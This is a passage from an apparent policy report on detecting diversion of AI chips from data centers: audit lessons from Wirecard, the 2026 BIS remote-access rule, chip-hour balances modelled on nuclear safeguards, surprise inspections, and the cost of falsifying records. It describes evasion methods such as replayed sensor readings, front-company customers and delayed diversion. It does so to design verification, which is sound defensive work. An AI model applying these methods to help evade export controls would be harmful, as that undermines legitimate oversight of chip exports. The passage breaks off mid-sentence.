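Wirecard, a German payments company in the country's leading share index, collapsed in June 2020, just after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditors faced a problem similar to detecting a decoy chip fleet, because much of its revenue supposedly came from work by distant partners that headquarters could not see.

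Wirecard said that in countries where it had no license, partner companies processed card payments for merchants it referred and owed it a commission. These partners accounted for about half of its reported revenue and most of its profit. The commissions supposedly went into accounts held by a trustee, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines, so the money did not have to appear in Wirecard's ordinary bank accounts.

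An auditor normally checks a bank balance by writing to the bank. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for several years relied on papers from the trustee and from Wirecard itself, without asking the Singapore bank directly. EY approved the accounts each year. The check was weak because everyone who supplied the evidence had an interest in the result.

Outsiders exposed the fraud by contacting the people named in the records. In January 2019, the Financial Times began publishing reports based on whistleblowers' documents. When its reporters contacted merchants that a partner in Dubai supposedly served, many had never heard of the partner. The German financial regulator responded to the early reports by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

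Wirecard then hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name. In April 2020, KPMG said it could not establish whether the partner revenue from 2016 to 2018 was real, partly because it had not received the underlying transaction data. Two months later, the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the €1.9 billion said that the documents bearing their names were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The company filed for insolvency within days.

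A verifier of cloud revenue should therefore find contact details for the bank and customers itself, and question them without going through the operator. Before accepting a revenue total, it should also ask for transaction data, which for a cloud company means invoices that identify the chips used and list the hours. The verifier can then compare an invoice for 1,000 chips with the register, job log and power readings for those chips, whereas Wirecard's auditors had no comparable physical record.

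Stronger confirmation would still not show where the money in an account came from, so the verifier would have to find that out separately. Wirecard's false balance was exposed when real banks denied it, but a circular scheme can put real money in a real account, and the bank would then truthfully confirm the balance.

### The remote-access rule

Many data centers outside the United States are now legally required to trace their customers' ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, imposed this duty in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule targets diversion of use, not decoys.

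BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

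"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million points. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832 points. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s, less than a tenth of the example fleet. Renting that many for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $17 million.

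The limit is on capacity, so the verifier cannot tell from a yearly total of chip-hours whether a site has exceeded it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s all year uses 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the limit. If it rents all 8,000 for two weeks, it uses only 2.7 million chip-hours but has more than ten times the permitted capacity. The verifier needs to know how many chips the customer could use at once.

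Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. Operators therefore can't avoid it by dividing work among connected buildings. Under the rule, if a site begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit after it receives its chips, the responsible party must get a license then. A customer's ownership can change during a contract, so checking it only at signing isn't enough.

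Splitting the work among unrelated providers seems harder to detect. Ansari raises this as a general weakness of customer checks, because one provider does not see what a customer rents from another. Five unconnected companies could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, and each would seem to be under the limit if it had no other such customers. Someone would need to compare all five customer lists to detect this.

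Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. The description of the work therefore matters legally, as well as the customer's name. An invoice looks the same whether the chips ranked products or trained a language model, so BIS would need evidence about the work to test a claim to the exemption.

The rule creates a reason to use front companies. An operator who wants to serve a Chinese developer without a license could bill an apparently unconnected firm in Singapore. The firm would be a false customer, but the work would be real, unlike the work billed to a decoy's sham customers. Ownership tracing can expose both schemes, but re-running the jobs would expose only the decoy, and only if the logged work was false. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes earlier guidance,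 from May 2026, that applied the same logic to buying chips, so that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license wherever it is.

### Records under the rule, and who sees them

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centers serving companies in those countries must identify their end users. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention meter readings, utilization data or invoices. Correctly identifying a customer's owners would satisfy much of the duty but would not show whether the customer used the chips.

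US export regulations already require companies to keep, for five years, records of covered transactions, including contracts, books of account and financial records. These rules mainly concern exports and transfers of the chips. It is less clear how far they apply to a data center's monthly bills, particularly for customers with no connection to China. A decoy operator could choose only such customers, and BIS would then have little reason under the rules to ask about them.

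BIS imposed a more specific duty in January 2026 for certain chips sold to China itself, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must give BIS lists of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The law firm Pillsbury says the recipient's customer checks must also screen out unauthorized remote users. Such a list would be a better starting point for catching sham customers than a general duty of care, because the verifier could contact the users on it.

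The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers, under a 2021 order on cyberattacks. A 2023 executive order on AI also called for such checks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027. Industry has objected to record-keeping before, in comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier system of worldwide chip controls that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that heavier transaction monitoring and record-keeping would burden companies. Confidentiality raises problems separate from that burden.

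Competitors could use a customer list to decide whom to approach, and a record of chip-hours can reveal when a laboratory has started a large training run. Ownership files contain personal information that local privacy law may protect. Cloud companies may be especially reluctant to give these records to Nvidia, which supplies their rivals and owns shares in some of them. BIS lets companies mark parts of their comments on the rule as business confidential, but a continuing flow of customer records would need stronger protection.

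One proposal, which Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim, limits the information that leaves the provider. The provider counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For the remote-access rule, it would also have to count how many chips the customer uses at the same time. This method protects honest customers well, but it can't distinguish real customers from sham ones, which requires someone who knows the customer's name and is free to contact them.

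An independent accounting firm could check an operator's customers without giving the full customer list to a government or chipmaker. It would choose customers at random, contact them directly, trace their owners, and report only the share of revenue it could not confirm. The operator should not choose or pay the firm. A regulator could collect the fee from all operators and assign the firms, so that no firm's income depended on pleasing a particular operator.

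## Combining the checks when honest fleets are often idle

Low power draw, low utilization readings and low revenue can all be signs of a decoy fleet, but an honest data center can show them too while it waits for a grid connection, a repair or a customer. A verifier monitoring many sites has to know how common honest idleness is before deciding how strongly an alarm suggests a decoy.

### How often honest chips sit idle

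In the United States, the best-documented cause of idle chips is a shortage of electricity. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, admitted in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", or buildings ready to house them.

Amazon has since bought chips well ahead of its power supply. TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, seen by Business Insider, in which the company expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more every month after that. Some racks went to warehouses because the data centers could not yet power them. At $50,000 a chip, the rough price used in the earlier estimates, the monthly $3 billion buys 60,000 chips, though the emails as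 reported don't show how many are in storage. One Amazon team complained of having no clear forecast for installing the racks, so even an honest company may struggle to tell a verifier when its chips will start running.

Weak demand doesn't explain those idle chips. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese account of the same emails by 龙, cites a price index in which renting an Nvidia B200 cost $6.01 an hour in October 2026, about 40% above its January low. When rents are that high, a lack of power is a believable reason for a chip to be idle, much more so than a lack of customers.

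Faults also leave some chips idle. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed for actual AI work* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that failures and restarts consume 10% of the power. This is a vendor's estimate of energy use, not idle hours. Public figures are even scarcer for commissioning (testing new equipment before it enters service) and for capacity that operators hold in reserve.

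In parts of China, data centers have power and chips but too few customers. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* and EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* both report that up to 80% of new capacity was unused in early 2025. Both took the figure from MIT Technology Review, which relied on local reports, so they count as one piece of evidence. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an analysis from an Australian think tank, puts utilization as low as 20–30% at some data centers in western China, which are far from customers and short of fibre links and skilled staff. Beijing wants every data center to reach 60% utilization, which gives operators a reason unrelated to smuggling to inflate their usage.

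A more recent figure, GPU utilization below 30%, appears in an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China’s AI Edge* (2026), an interview with the head of a power-grid research institute. The figure deserves some caution because of that source, and because the summary doesn't specify whether it means a share of time or of arithmetic capacity. That same spring, Chinese AI companies were rationing their services because they lacked computing power, according to Caixin's *Computing shortage forces Chinese AI firms to ration services* (2026). Chips can evidently sit idle in a country that is short of computing power, so a national average is a poor guide to whether a particular site should be busy.

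There appears to be no published idle rate for Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected diversion has taken place. A verifier there would have to estimate the rate by inspecting a random sample of sites, including ones that have raised no alarm.

### What a single alarm is worth

Suppose a verifier watches 1,000 sites, of which 10 are decoys, using a check that flags 90% of decoys and 5% of honest sites. On average, it flags 9 decoys and 49.5 honest sites, so only 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15%, of the flagged sites are decoys. Most of the alarms are false because honest sites outnumber decoys 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms.

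The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of decoys flagged ÷ share of honest sites flagged)

The odds that a site is a decoy start at 10 to 990, and an alarm multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. An alarm from a second check with the same rates multiplies them by 18 again if its errors are independent of the first check's. In that case, the second check flags 8.1 of the 9 decoys that failed the first check but only about 2.5 of the 49.5 honest sites that did, so a site that fails both is a decoy about 77% of the time. Requiring both alarms misses about two of the 10 decoys, while the first check alone misses one. Flagging every site that fails either check would catch nearly all 10 decoys, along with about 97 honest sites.

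A false-alarm rate of 5% is too optimistic for a check that only looks for idle chips. If 30% of honest sites are as quiet as a decoy, the check flags 297 of the 990 honest sites, and only about 3% of its alarms point to real decoys. The remedy is to compare each site with its own declaration instead of with a busy site. For example, if an operator has declared a hall idle until its transformer arrives, low power draw there does not raise an alarm.

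Nobody knows the real error rates of these checks. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms. Kimpson's studies that autumn reported some figures, but they covered a simulated facility and a single chip, and they tested for hidden training rather than decoys. Overall accuracy can't replace these error rates, because a check that never flagged anything would classify 99% of these 1,000 sites correctly.

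### Checks that share a source or a cause

If both checks draw on the same record, the second repeats the first one's result and the 15% doesn't change, just as a second news report of China's 80% figure added nothing to the first. Several of the checks described so far share records in this way.

| Checks that look separate | What they share | What could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' utilization, temperature and power readings | The operator's software | A replay of old readings |
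| The workload log and the operator's invoices | Often the same scheduling records | An invented job |
| An invoice and the customer's copy | The same contract | A sham customer |
| The location check and the signed firmware check | Secret keys held in the chip | Somebody who has extracted the keys |
| Facility power and heat | The same electricity | An electric heater |

Separate records can still make an honest site look like a decoy if one innocent cause affects them all. An honest site with no customers draws little power, gives off little heat and reports little revenue, and the utility, the verifier's thermometers and the tax office each record this accurately. Suppose half of the honest sites that fail the first check fail the second for the same reason. About 25 honest sites then fail both checks, along with the 8.1 decoys, so 25% of the sites that fail both are decoys instead of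 77%.

More evidence that a site is quiet therefore doesn't show why it is quiet. The second check should be one that an honest idle fleet would pass, such as a full-load test or a surprise task, because idle chips can start work when asked and missing chips can't. Failing either test, combined with a low meter reading, would be strong evidence of dummies, stripped boards or removed chips.

Two kinds of decoy would still pass: idle fleets that an operator is saving to divert later, and chips that run for sham customers. For sham customers, the second check has to examine who paid and why.

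### A balance of chip-hours

Nuclear inspectors also have to decide whether a gap in the records means diversion or just a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, works with a quantity called material unaccounted for (MUF). Inspectors calculate it for one area of a facility over a set period:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

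The part in brackets is the stock expected from the books, and the closing stock is the amount physically counted. If the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects MUF to be zero and investigates any other result, which may turn out to be an accounting mistake. If it is a powder or a liquid, a small difference is normal because measurement is imperfect. The IAEA's expected error for a balance is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant, but 25% for separately stored waste.

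An AI fleet needs both kinds of balance. Chips are countable, so a full count should match the register exactly, and a single missing chip needs an explanation. Chip-hours behave more like powder:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − sold − internal − maintenance − declared idle

"Internal" hours are the operator's own work. An operator that fills in every term itself can make the balance come to zero by calling the remainder idle. The verifier therefore needs outside evidence for each term. Here is one month at the 8,000-chip site, with invented but plausible figures:

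| Term | Evidence | Chip-hours | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available: 8,000 chips for 30 days | Register | 5,760,000 | None |
| Sold | Invoices that customers confirm | 3,200,000 | 32,000 |
| Internal | Workload log, with a sample re-run | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| Maintenance | Manufacturer's repair records | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Declared idle | Trusted meters on the servers | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |
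| Unexplained | What remains | 360,000 | 138,000 |

The last error combines the others, assuming they are independent. The unexplained hours are equivalent to 500 chips missing all month and are 2.6 times their likely error. That error is about 2.4% of the available hours, so even this fairly well-documented balance is less precise than the balance expected at a plutonium plant.

Whether 2.6 counts as an alarm depends on how many false alarms the verifier can handle. The IAEA describes limits of two or three times the error as typical. If the errors follow a bell curve and the verifier tests only for missing hours, the lower limit flags 2.3% of honest sites and the higher one 0.13%. Among 990 honest sites, that is about 23 false alarms a month at the lower limit and about one at the higher. The example site falls between the two limits, which seems a good reason to ask for more records but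 not to send inspectors.

At the higher limit, the unexplained hours at this site could equal those of 576 missing chips without raising an alarm. Whether that is too many depends on what the verifier is trying to prevent. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. Chips have no agreed equivalent, though the remote-access rule's limit of about 758 H100s is one candidate. If that many chips were missing and the operator had not explained their hours, the balance would raise an alarm in about 83% of months.

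Smaller losses may show up over time, and the IAEA also adds up MUF across successive periods. If 100,000 chip-hours go unexplained every month, each month's gap is well within the error for that month. After a year the total is 1.2 million, while the random error has grown only to about 480,000 because highs and lows partly cancel. Systematic errors don't cancel, so a wrong figure for a server's idle power could produce the same steady drift at an honest site.

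The balance can also be negative, which means the operator has accounted for more hours than its registered chips could supply. The operator may have exaggerated its sales, as a decoy operator would, or it may have unregistered chips, which would suggest hidden computing.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The verifier has to sample idle hours while they are happening, because they leave nothing to count later. Missing plutonium, by contrast, still exists, and inspectors may find it at the next count.

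In the example, a million idle chip-hours means that about 1,390 chips, or 174 servers, are idle at any moment. Suppose the verifier has no meters on individual servers, and whole servers holding 500 of those chips are missing. If the verifier picks 10 servers at random from that hour's idle list and requires them to start work, it has about a 99% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

Operators should also give a reason for declared idle hours that someone outside the company can confirm. The utility can confirm when it will connect a building, and the manufacturer can confirm which parts have failed. Weak demand is harder to confirm, but an operator with unsold chips would normally advertise them. The verifier could place an ordinary order through a third party and see whether the operator can fill it.

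Unexplained chip-hours are more ambiguous than unexplained plutonium because the chips may have done undeclared work, stood idle without anyone recording it, or been in another country. Chips are also harder to catch in transit because, as Ansari points out, they don't emit radiation that can be detected at a border, as nuclear material does.

Nuclear inspectors don't rely on accounts alone. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, Sandia National Laboratories' guide to nuclear material accounting, describes accounting as a complement to sealed containers and surveillance cameras. Seals would suit racks that an operator expects to leave idle for months, as they would boxed servers. They would show whether the chips counted at the last visit are still inside, which the balance of hours can't show.

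### From desk checks to a site visit

Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive and unable to monitor sites continuously. It therefore makes sense to run cheap remote checks everywhere and use the results to decide where to send inspectors.

| Step | Check | When | What an alarm should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchases against declared buildings, grid connections and start dates | At each large purchase | A request for the missing building or date |
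| 2 | Location check and signed firmware check | Often, and automatically | A repeat, then an explanation for each silent chip |
| 3 | Chip-hour balance, compared with the utility's records | Monthly | Supporting records for the doubtful terms |
| 4 | Direct questions to customers, the utility and manufacturers | After an alarm, and at random | A surprise task, or a wider look at who is paying |
| 5 | Surprise task, with a trusted meter running | After an alarm, and at random | A visit at short notice |
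| 6 | Site visit with a full-load test and servers opened at random | After an alarm, and at random | A larger sample, then a full count and a report to the regulator |

Chips that the operator has declared as in storage skip the steps that need a running machine and go to a visit sooner.

Before the visit, an alarm in this sequence can justify a pause in new chip sales, but not an accusation. The pause is easy to reverse if the operator has a good explanation. Nvidia did roughly this when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to open its boxes. In the 1,000-site example, with two independent checks before each visit, inspectors would go to about 11 sites instead of 59.

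In a strict sequence, a decoy that passes the early steps never faces the later ones. Sham customers are the clearest case, because their hours balance and they might fail only at step 4. The verifier therefore has to question some customers of operators that passed every earlier step.

After two checks, about two of the 10 decoys are among the roughly 989 sites that inspectors would not otherwise visit. Fifty random visits a year to those sites would have about a 10% chance of finding one. The visits are probably still worth making because they would show how often honest sites are idle and how often each check is wrong. The verifier needs those rates to calculate how likely an alarm is to indicate a decoy.

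### Why the timing must be unpredictable

An operator who knows the date of an inspection can bring chips back for it or borrow some from another site. The IAEA makes unannounced visits, and it inspects two or more facilities at nearly the same time when they might lend each other material and have it counted twice. The equivalent for AI chips is to challenge all of an operator's sites, and those of its business partners, in the same minute.

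Suppose a site has a 1 in 26 chance of a visit each week, which averages two visits a year. If the operator sends chips away for 13 weeks, there is a 40% chance that an inspector arrives while they are gone. If the chips are gone for a full year, the chance is 87%. If inspectors notice the gap on only 90% of visits, the chances of detection fall to 37% and 84%. If the two visits were on fixed dates instead, the operator could avoid detection by bringing the chips back before each one.

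Short-notice inspections work better if the operator has already committed to a declaration. At nuclear fuel plants, operators submit their operating data in near real time to an electronic "mailbox", and the IAEA bases short-notice random inspections on those submissions. A cloud company could similarly submit a list each morning of which servers are busy, idle or under repair. An inspector who arrived that afternoon would compare the servers with that morning's list, which the operator could no longer adjust.

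The notice given before a check has to be shorter than the time it takes to bring the chips back. Remote tasks can easily meet this condition because they need no notice. Visits are harder to make at short notice, because a foreign inspector who needs a visa for each trip gives notice by applying for one.

Operators will object that surprise visits expose their customers' secrets. The IAEA handles a similar problem at some enrichment plants through an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, take samples and check seals, under rules that protect the sensitive technology. Inspectors at a data center could check serial numbers, seals and meters without seeing any customer's data.

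## What it costs to fake consistent records

Inspectors can visit a site only a few times a year, so an operator with a decoy fleet spends most of its effort keeping records consistent between visits. Some records cost almost nothing to falsify, while others cost as much as doing the work honestly. The operator of the example site declares 8,000 chips that are busy half the time, so the site should draw 6.5 MW on average and earn about $88 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour.

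### What a false record requires

| Record | What a false one requires | Added cost per chip per year | Who outside the company might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization and temperature reported by the chips | Software | Almost nothing | Nobody, until someone compares it with a trusted meter |
| Trusted power meter | Real electricity, and equipment to use it | $570 | Anyone who opens a server |
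| Heat | Nothing beyond the electricity | $0 | Anyone who opens a server |
| Revenue that customers confirm | Money moved through other companies | $550 | Banks, tax offices, the customers' staff |
| Correct outputs for sampled jobs | Real computing | $11,000 | Whoever supplies the computing |

Drawing 6.5 MW for a year takes about 57,000 MWh and also produces the heat at no extra cost. At $80 per MWh, the electricity costs $4.6 million, or $570 a chip.

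False revenue costs the operator less than its face value because most of the money comes back. If taxes and fees take 5% of the $88 million as it circulates, the operator loses $4.4 million, or $550 a chip. The 5% is an assumption, and it could easily be too low for payments that cross several borders.

Producing correct outputs costs about twenty times as much as the electricity. The operator doesn't know which logged jobs the verifier will re-run, so it must actually have run nearly all of them. That takes 35 million chip-hours, or $88 million at the market price. An operator that keeps genuine chips busy with synthetic load loses a similar amount in rent from real customers.

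Reported readings are the easiest records to fake because the operator's software can replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier that examines the readings will prevent this. They propose using a probe that the verifier owns, but this shifts some of the burden to the verifier, who needs physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

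New hardware could make false readings much more expensive. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a processor to each chip that monitors its work, inside an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. To falsify readings, the operator would then have to break into thousands of enclosures without leaving marks. They estimate that chips with this hardware built in would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but it would be easier to defeat.

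### What a smuggled chip is worth

Faking power use and revenue without doing any real computing costs about $1,120 per chip per year. An evader would compare this with the premium that a chip sells for in a place where the rules forbid it.

*倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), puts the US factory price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips at about $550,000. It also gives traders' quotes in Shenzhen between April and October 2026. Earlier prices come from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report that the price had more than doubled from 4 million yuan in six months. The latest figure comes from 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar and assumes eight chips per server.

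| Date | Price in China | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | At most $6,000 |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | $34,000–62,000 |
| 8 September 2026, for delivery in 4–8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) | $123,000 |
| 10 October 2026 | 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $248,000 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $306,000 |

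The two highest prices are the least reliable because they are quotes, and it's not clear that many servers sell at those prices. One broker whom 财经杂志 followed spent two months looking for a B300 server in Shenzhen without closing a deal, and resellers told the South China Morning Post that the servers had already sold out. The September price is more reliable because it comes from a written contract. It includes China's 13% import tax. Without the tax, the premium is about $100,000 a chip, which the operator would have to share with brokers and shippers.

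Faking a chip's power and revenue records for a year costs about 1% of the $100,000 premium for diverting it. If an operator diverted all 8,000 chips, it and its partners would gain $800 million and spend $9 million a year on the deception, so electricity bills and bank fees will not deter anyone at these prices.

### How much the inputs matter

The $80 per MWh electricity price is on the low side. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives average August prices of $96 per MWh for industrial customers and $145 for commercial ones. *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say* (Tang, 2025) reports that analysts expected large data centers there to pay about 60 sen per kilowatt-hour, or about $143 per MWh at the time.

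The $2.50 rental price is also out of date for the newest chips. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports an index price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 on 24 November, up from $4.55 a year earlier. At $7.19, the half-sold fleet should earn $252 million a year, so the operator has to circulate correspondingly more money.

| Change to the inputs | Cost of false power and revenue, per chip per year |
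|---|---|
| None | $1,120 |
| Electricity at $96 per MWh | $1,230 |
| Electricity at $145 per MWh | $1,580 |
| Chips that draw twice as much power | $1,690 |
| Rental price of $7.19 an hour | $2,140 |
| Taxes and fees of 20% | $2,760 |
| $145 electricity, double power, $7.19 rent and 20% fees together | $8,360 |

These figures leave out the cost of the building. If space for 8 MW of servers rents for $150 per kilowatt a month, which is only a guess, it adds $14.4 million a year, or $1,800 a chip. The operator would spend less by declaring the fleet idle. The fleet would then need only 2.6 MW, or about $230 of electricity per chip, and the operator wouldn't have to fake any revenue, but the declaration might lead the verifier to ask for a demonstration.

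In the most expensive case in the table, a premium of $100,000 pays for about 12 years of false records. The premium matters far more than any other input. A year ago it was at most $6,000, and five years of false records at the original $1,120 a year would have used up nearly all of it. The same checks might therefore have made smuggling unprofitable in late 2025 but have almost no effect on its profits now. A regulator can't count on the cost of faking records to deter smugglers when export controls themselves push up the premium.

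### Why a perfect fake needs working chips

Some checks can be passed only by doing real computing, which requires the chips the evader wanted to send away. Suppose a verifier can re-run any logged job, give the whole fleet a surprise task with a deadline, and monitor the power reaching each server. To pass, the operator needs enough computing capacity to produce the right answers on time, and the site has to draw power while producing them. If the answers must also carry signatures from the registered chips, those chips have to be present and working. An operator that can do all this has not diverted its fleet, so it has no reason to fake its records.

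The argument depends on linking the checks to each other. Otherwise, chips elsewhere could compute the answers while some other load draws the power on site. The verifier needs to know which particular chip did a particular job and when, and today's chips don't sign their outputs in a way that would show this. The closest a verifier can get is to have an inspector visit and open the servers while a task is running.

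An operator could get around this argument by diverting its new chips and keeping older ones on site to do the declared work. Nvidia's published peak performance for the H100 is about 3.2 times that of the A100, so matching one H100 takes more than three A100s, which together draw about 1,270 W at their rated power, compared with 700 W for the H100. A deadline set for H100s would expose a one-for-one swap, and a power meter could expose the extra A100s needed to meet it. The substitution works best when the operator declares light use and the verifier only re-runs logged jobs.

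Old chips are also no longer cheap. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price in China and now sell for up to $82,000. At that price, the three or so servers needed to replace one H100 server would cost about $260,000. An evader might find them cheaper outside China, but would be competing for them with the buyers who drove up the price.

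An operator could also rent computing from another cloud company and pass the work off as the site's own. At $7.19 an hour, replacing the work of a B300 that is busy half the time costs about $31,500 a year, so a $100,000 premium covers little more than three years. Plenty of capacity is available to rent at the moment. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which compiles the price index, told Bloomberg that Asia-Pacific cloud companies with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. But the supplier's record of the sale could expose the operator.

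**The argument fails completely if the chips are real and only the customer's identity is faked**, because every physical record is then true. The operator needs only a front company, which costs far less than $550 a chip, and the hidden customer pays the bill. Operators now have more reason to do this. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad face a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, which an operator could appear to meet by relabelling a few Chinese customers. 方 also reports that B300 rents inside China have risen by nearly 10% since mid-November while American rents have fallen. A Chinese company may therefore be willing to pay extra to hide its identity.

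Some operators seem to have chosen to sell chips rather than hide their customers. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays a CNBC report that after the remote-access rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s that were meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Selling is a lawful response to the rule if the buyers are permitted to have the chips. But it also moves thousands of chips to new owners within weeks, and a register that doesn't record resales will no longer show who owns them.

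### Chips that leave after the checks end

An evader can avoid faking records by keeping the real chips in place until nobody is checking. An employee of a Chinese chip-services firm told 财经杂志 that servers ordered through Nvidia's top-tier distributors must first be switched on in a third country, and then travel to mainland China through places such as Hong Kong. This is one trader's account, but a server moved this way would pass any test at start-up, because the real chips would still be there and the records would be accurate.

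A single visit has the same weakness. The magazine also describes a case in Taiwan, where prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August over illegal server exports. The prosecutors say a buyer of eight or more of these servers must accept an on-site inspection by the manufacturer. The inspection would show that the buyer had somewhere to put the servers, but it would be weak evidence of where they will be next year.

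An operator can wait to divert chips without losing money, because it can rent them out honestly in the meantime. Chips usually lose value as they age, which discourages waiting, but the price of old A100 servers suggests that depreciation isn't a reliable deterrent while China is short of chips, and that checks should continue for at least five years after a sale.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that owners report every resale and relocation, that enforcement officers make more in-person visits, and that tamper-evident cameras confirm that the declared chips remain on site. It also calls for verifying that chips an operator declares broken or obsolete have been decommissioned. Without this check, an operator could easily explain a missing chip as scrapped, and even a five-year-old chip may be worth smuggling. Cameras show racks leaving the building but may not show someone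 removing a few boards from a rack, so the verifier still has to open some servers.

### Why agreement over time is harder to fake

A single false record only has to look plausible, but a year of them also has to show the data center responding to events as a working one would, including many events outside the operator's control.

Suppose a fault shuts down the example site for four hours. The meter should show 26 MWh less than usual. The workload log should show interrupted jobs and about 16,000 fewer chip-hours, and on-demand customers should pay around $40,000 less. Some customers will complain, and some servers may need new parts when the power returns. If the operator was using heaters to imitate the chips' power draw, the meter reading would drop anyway, but the operator would have to falsify all the other records to match.

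Weather is a useful test of records fabricated by hand, because cooling takes more power in summer. If the PUE rises from 1.2 in winter to 1.4 in summer, 5 MW of computing needs 6 MW in January and 7 MW in July. Electric heaters inside the hall would produce nearly the same seasonal pattern because the cooling system has to remove their heat too, but heaters elsewhere on the site would not.

Prices also change. The B300 index fell from $7.72 to $7.19 in less than a month, so new on-demand invoices for that period should have shown lower prices, while invoices under long contracts should have stayed the same. The remote-access rule caused a larger shock in November by cutting off Chinese demand. At a site that served Chinese companies, power use, logged jobs and new sales should all have fallen. A site that reported no change could have a good explanation, such as customers from other countries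 or the 17 February deadline for sites already over the limit, but the verifier can check that explanation.

If 20 events a year each leave a mark in six records, the forger has to get 120 entries right. Assuming, for illustration, a 98% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a perfect year is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. A forger who generates all the records from one simulation of the site would make fewer mistakes, but can't use it to write the utility's records or the supplier's delivery notes. The forger also has to hand over its records promptly, whereas the verifier can recheck an event a year later with information that nobody had at the time.

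Faking more records also takes more people. In the Super Micro case, the replicas only had to pass warehouse inspections, yet the alleged scheme involved an auditor, executives at Company-1 and several brokers. According to Nonproarchive, prosecutors also describe encrypted messages to coordinate responses. A decoy fleet declared as running would need technicians to look after machines that do nothing and customers to pay for work they never receive. If each person has a 2% chance of talking in a given year, a scheme with 10 people has a 45% chance of exposure within three years, and one with 30 people has an 84% chance. The true rate is unknown, but Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programs as a way to find hidden data centers, and rewards should also make people more likely to report decoys.

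### Records that agree too well

Measurements contain errors, so even honest records never match exactly. The likely error in the example site's monthly balance was 138,000 chip-hours. An honest operator's unexplained chip-hours should exceed that, in either direction, in about four months of the year. If they are within a few thousand of zero every month, someone may have chosen the figures to make the records balance.

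A verifier can turn this into a test by adding up a year of gaps:

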